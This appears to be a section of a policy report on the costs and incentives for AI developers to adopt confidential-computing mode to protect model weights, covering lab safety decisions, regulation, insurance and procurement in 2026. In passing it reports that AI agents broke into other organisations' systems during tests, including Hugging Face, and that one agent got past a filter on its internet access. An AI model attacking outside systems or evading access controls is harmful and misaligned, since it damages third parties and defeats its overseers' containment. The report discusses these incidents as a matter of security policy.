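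### What the laboratories gave up in 2026

Several decisions by leading developers in 2026 show how they weigh safety against speed. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone, although it will admit outside evaluators.

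This supports Ladish's argument. A company that doesn't want to stop while others continue may also be reluctant to accept a permanent overhead that others avoid. But a company that stops gives up all progress until it resumes, whereas one that accepts a 3% overhead loses only about 11 days of output a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in the year, after their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. In a July test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments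 for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent slipped past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Indian Express adds that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

These companies were therefore willing to lose weeks of training, at least as much time as a 3% overhead would take in a year. That counts against the view that they will refuse any security measure that slows them down. But each pause followed an embarrassing incident and was meant to be temporary. A company short of capacity may also lose less from a pause than it seems, because it can use the freed accelerators to serve customers. Confidential mode would slow the accelerators indefinitely, without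 an incident to justify it.

The incidents also had little to do with the threat that confidential mode addresses. A TEE doesn't stop a program inside it from sending requests to the internet if the program's owner has given it a connection. An agent could attack another company's website from a confidential virtual machine, and attestation would correctly confirm that the machine was running the approved software. Confidential mode might help in one related case, where an agent breaks into a host and tries to copy another model's weights from memory. Developers need network restrictions, monitoring and limited permissions to keep agents inside their test environments. That work needs the same security engineers as confidential mode, so the incidents of 2026 may have delayed the adoption of confidential mode.

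### What could shift the balance

Cloud companies could change the result without charging a visible premium by renting out GPUs with confidential mode on by default. Customers who didn't care would mostly leave it on if they didn't notice the difference, but they would notice a 26% performance loss. Earlier defences, such as Linux's short-lived STIBP default, suggest that customers would complain and the companies would turn it off again. Serving software therefore has to include the patches before the default can change.

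A large buyer, such as a government or a group of hospitals, can remove the competitive disadvantage of confidential mode for its own contracts by accepting bids only from providers that use it. Every bidder then has the overhead, so none can undercut the others by avoiding it. The buyer can use attestation to check compliance without auditing a data centre. This would give only limited protection to model weights, because a provider could satisfy the contract with a few separate servers.

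Liability would make a company count more of the harm to outsiders. If a court made the developer in the example above pay a tenth of the outsiders' $200 billion loss, the developer's own loss would double to $40 billion, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a $0.44 billion cost would fall from 2.2 percentage points to 1.1. But victims would have to prove that an attacker used the stolen model, and Ladish points out that most attacks by states are never detected. A company also can't pay more than it has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so even the richest start-up would have no financial reason to worry about harm far beyond that.

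Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that use confidential mode, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but they have few past thefts of weights on which to base a discount. They are also wary of covering attacks of the kind that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude at least the most severe losses from state-backed attacks. A developer gets no discount for preventing a theft that its policy excludes.

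Some legal duties to protect weights were in force by late 2026. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $36 billion, that would be about $1.1 billion, which is more than the yearly cost of confidential mode on patched inference servers but much less than the cost on unpatched ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that includes the security of unreleased weights. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than even a 3% overhead would cost OpenAI in a day.

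Neither law mentions confidential computing in these provisions. A regulator could decide that "adequate" includes it. But RAND introduces it only at SL4, and a developer could reasonably argue that a lower level is adequate for its current models. SC Media's columnist describes confidential computing as an addition to compliance frameworks.

Export controls might offer a faster route. The rule behind November's surplus took effect on 19 November, three days after the government announced it, and requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence for advanced American chips. The government could make confidential mode a licence condition for accelerators that hold an American developer's weights abroad. Mint's account of the current rule mentions no such condition.

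Thiergart prefers rewards, and suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. Cheaper power would help only a little. If a B300 and its share of the server and cooling draw 2 kilowatts, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to $0.20 an hour, or just under 3% of the $7.19 hourly rent. Even free electricity would only roughly cover the overhead on a patched server.

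Exemptions from building regulations could be worth much more. If they let a company open a data centre one month earlier, the extra month of output would make up for a 3% overhead for nearly three years, or a 26% overhead for about four months. The company would also see this benefit at once, unlike that of an averted theft, which never appears in its accounts.
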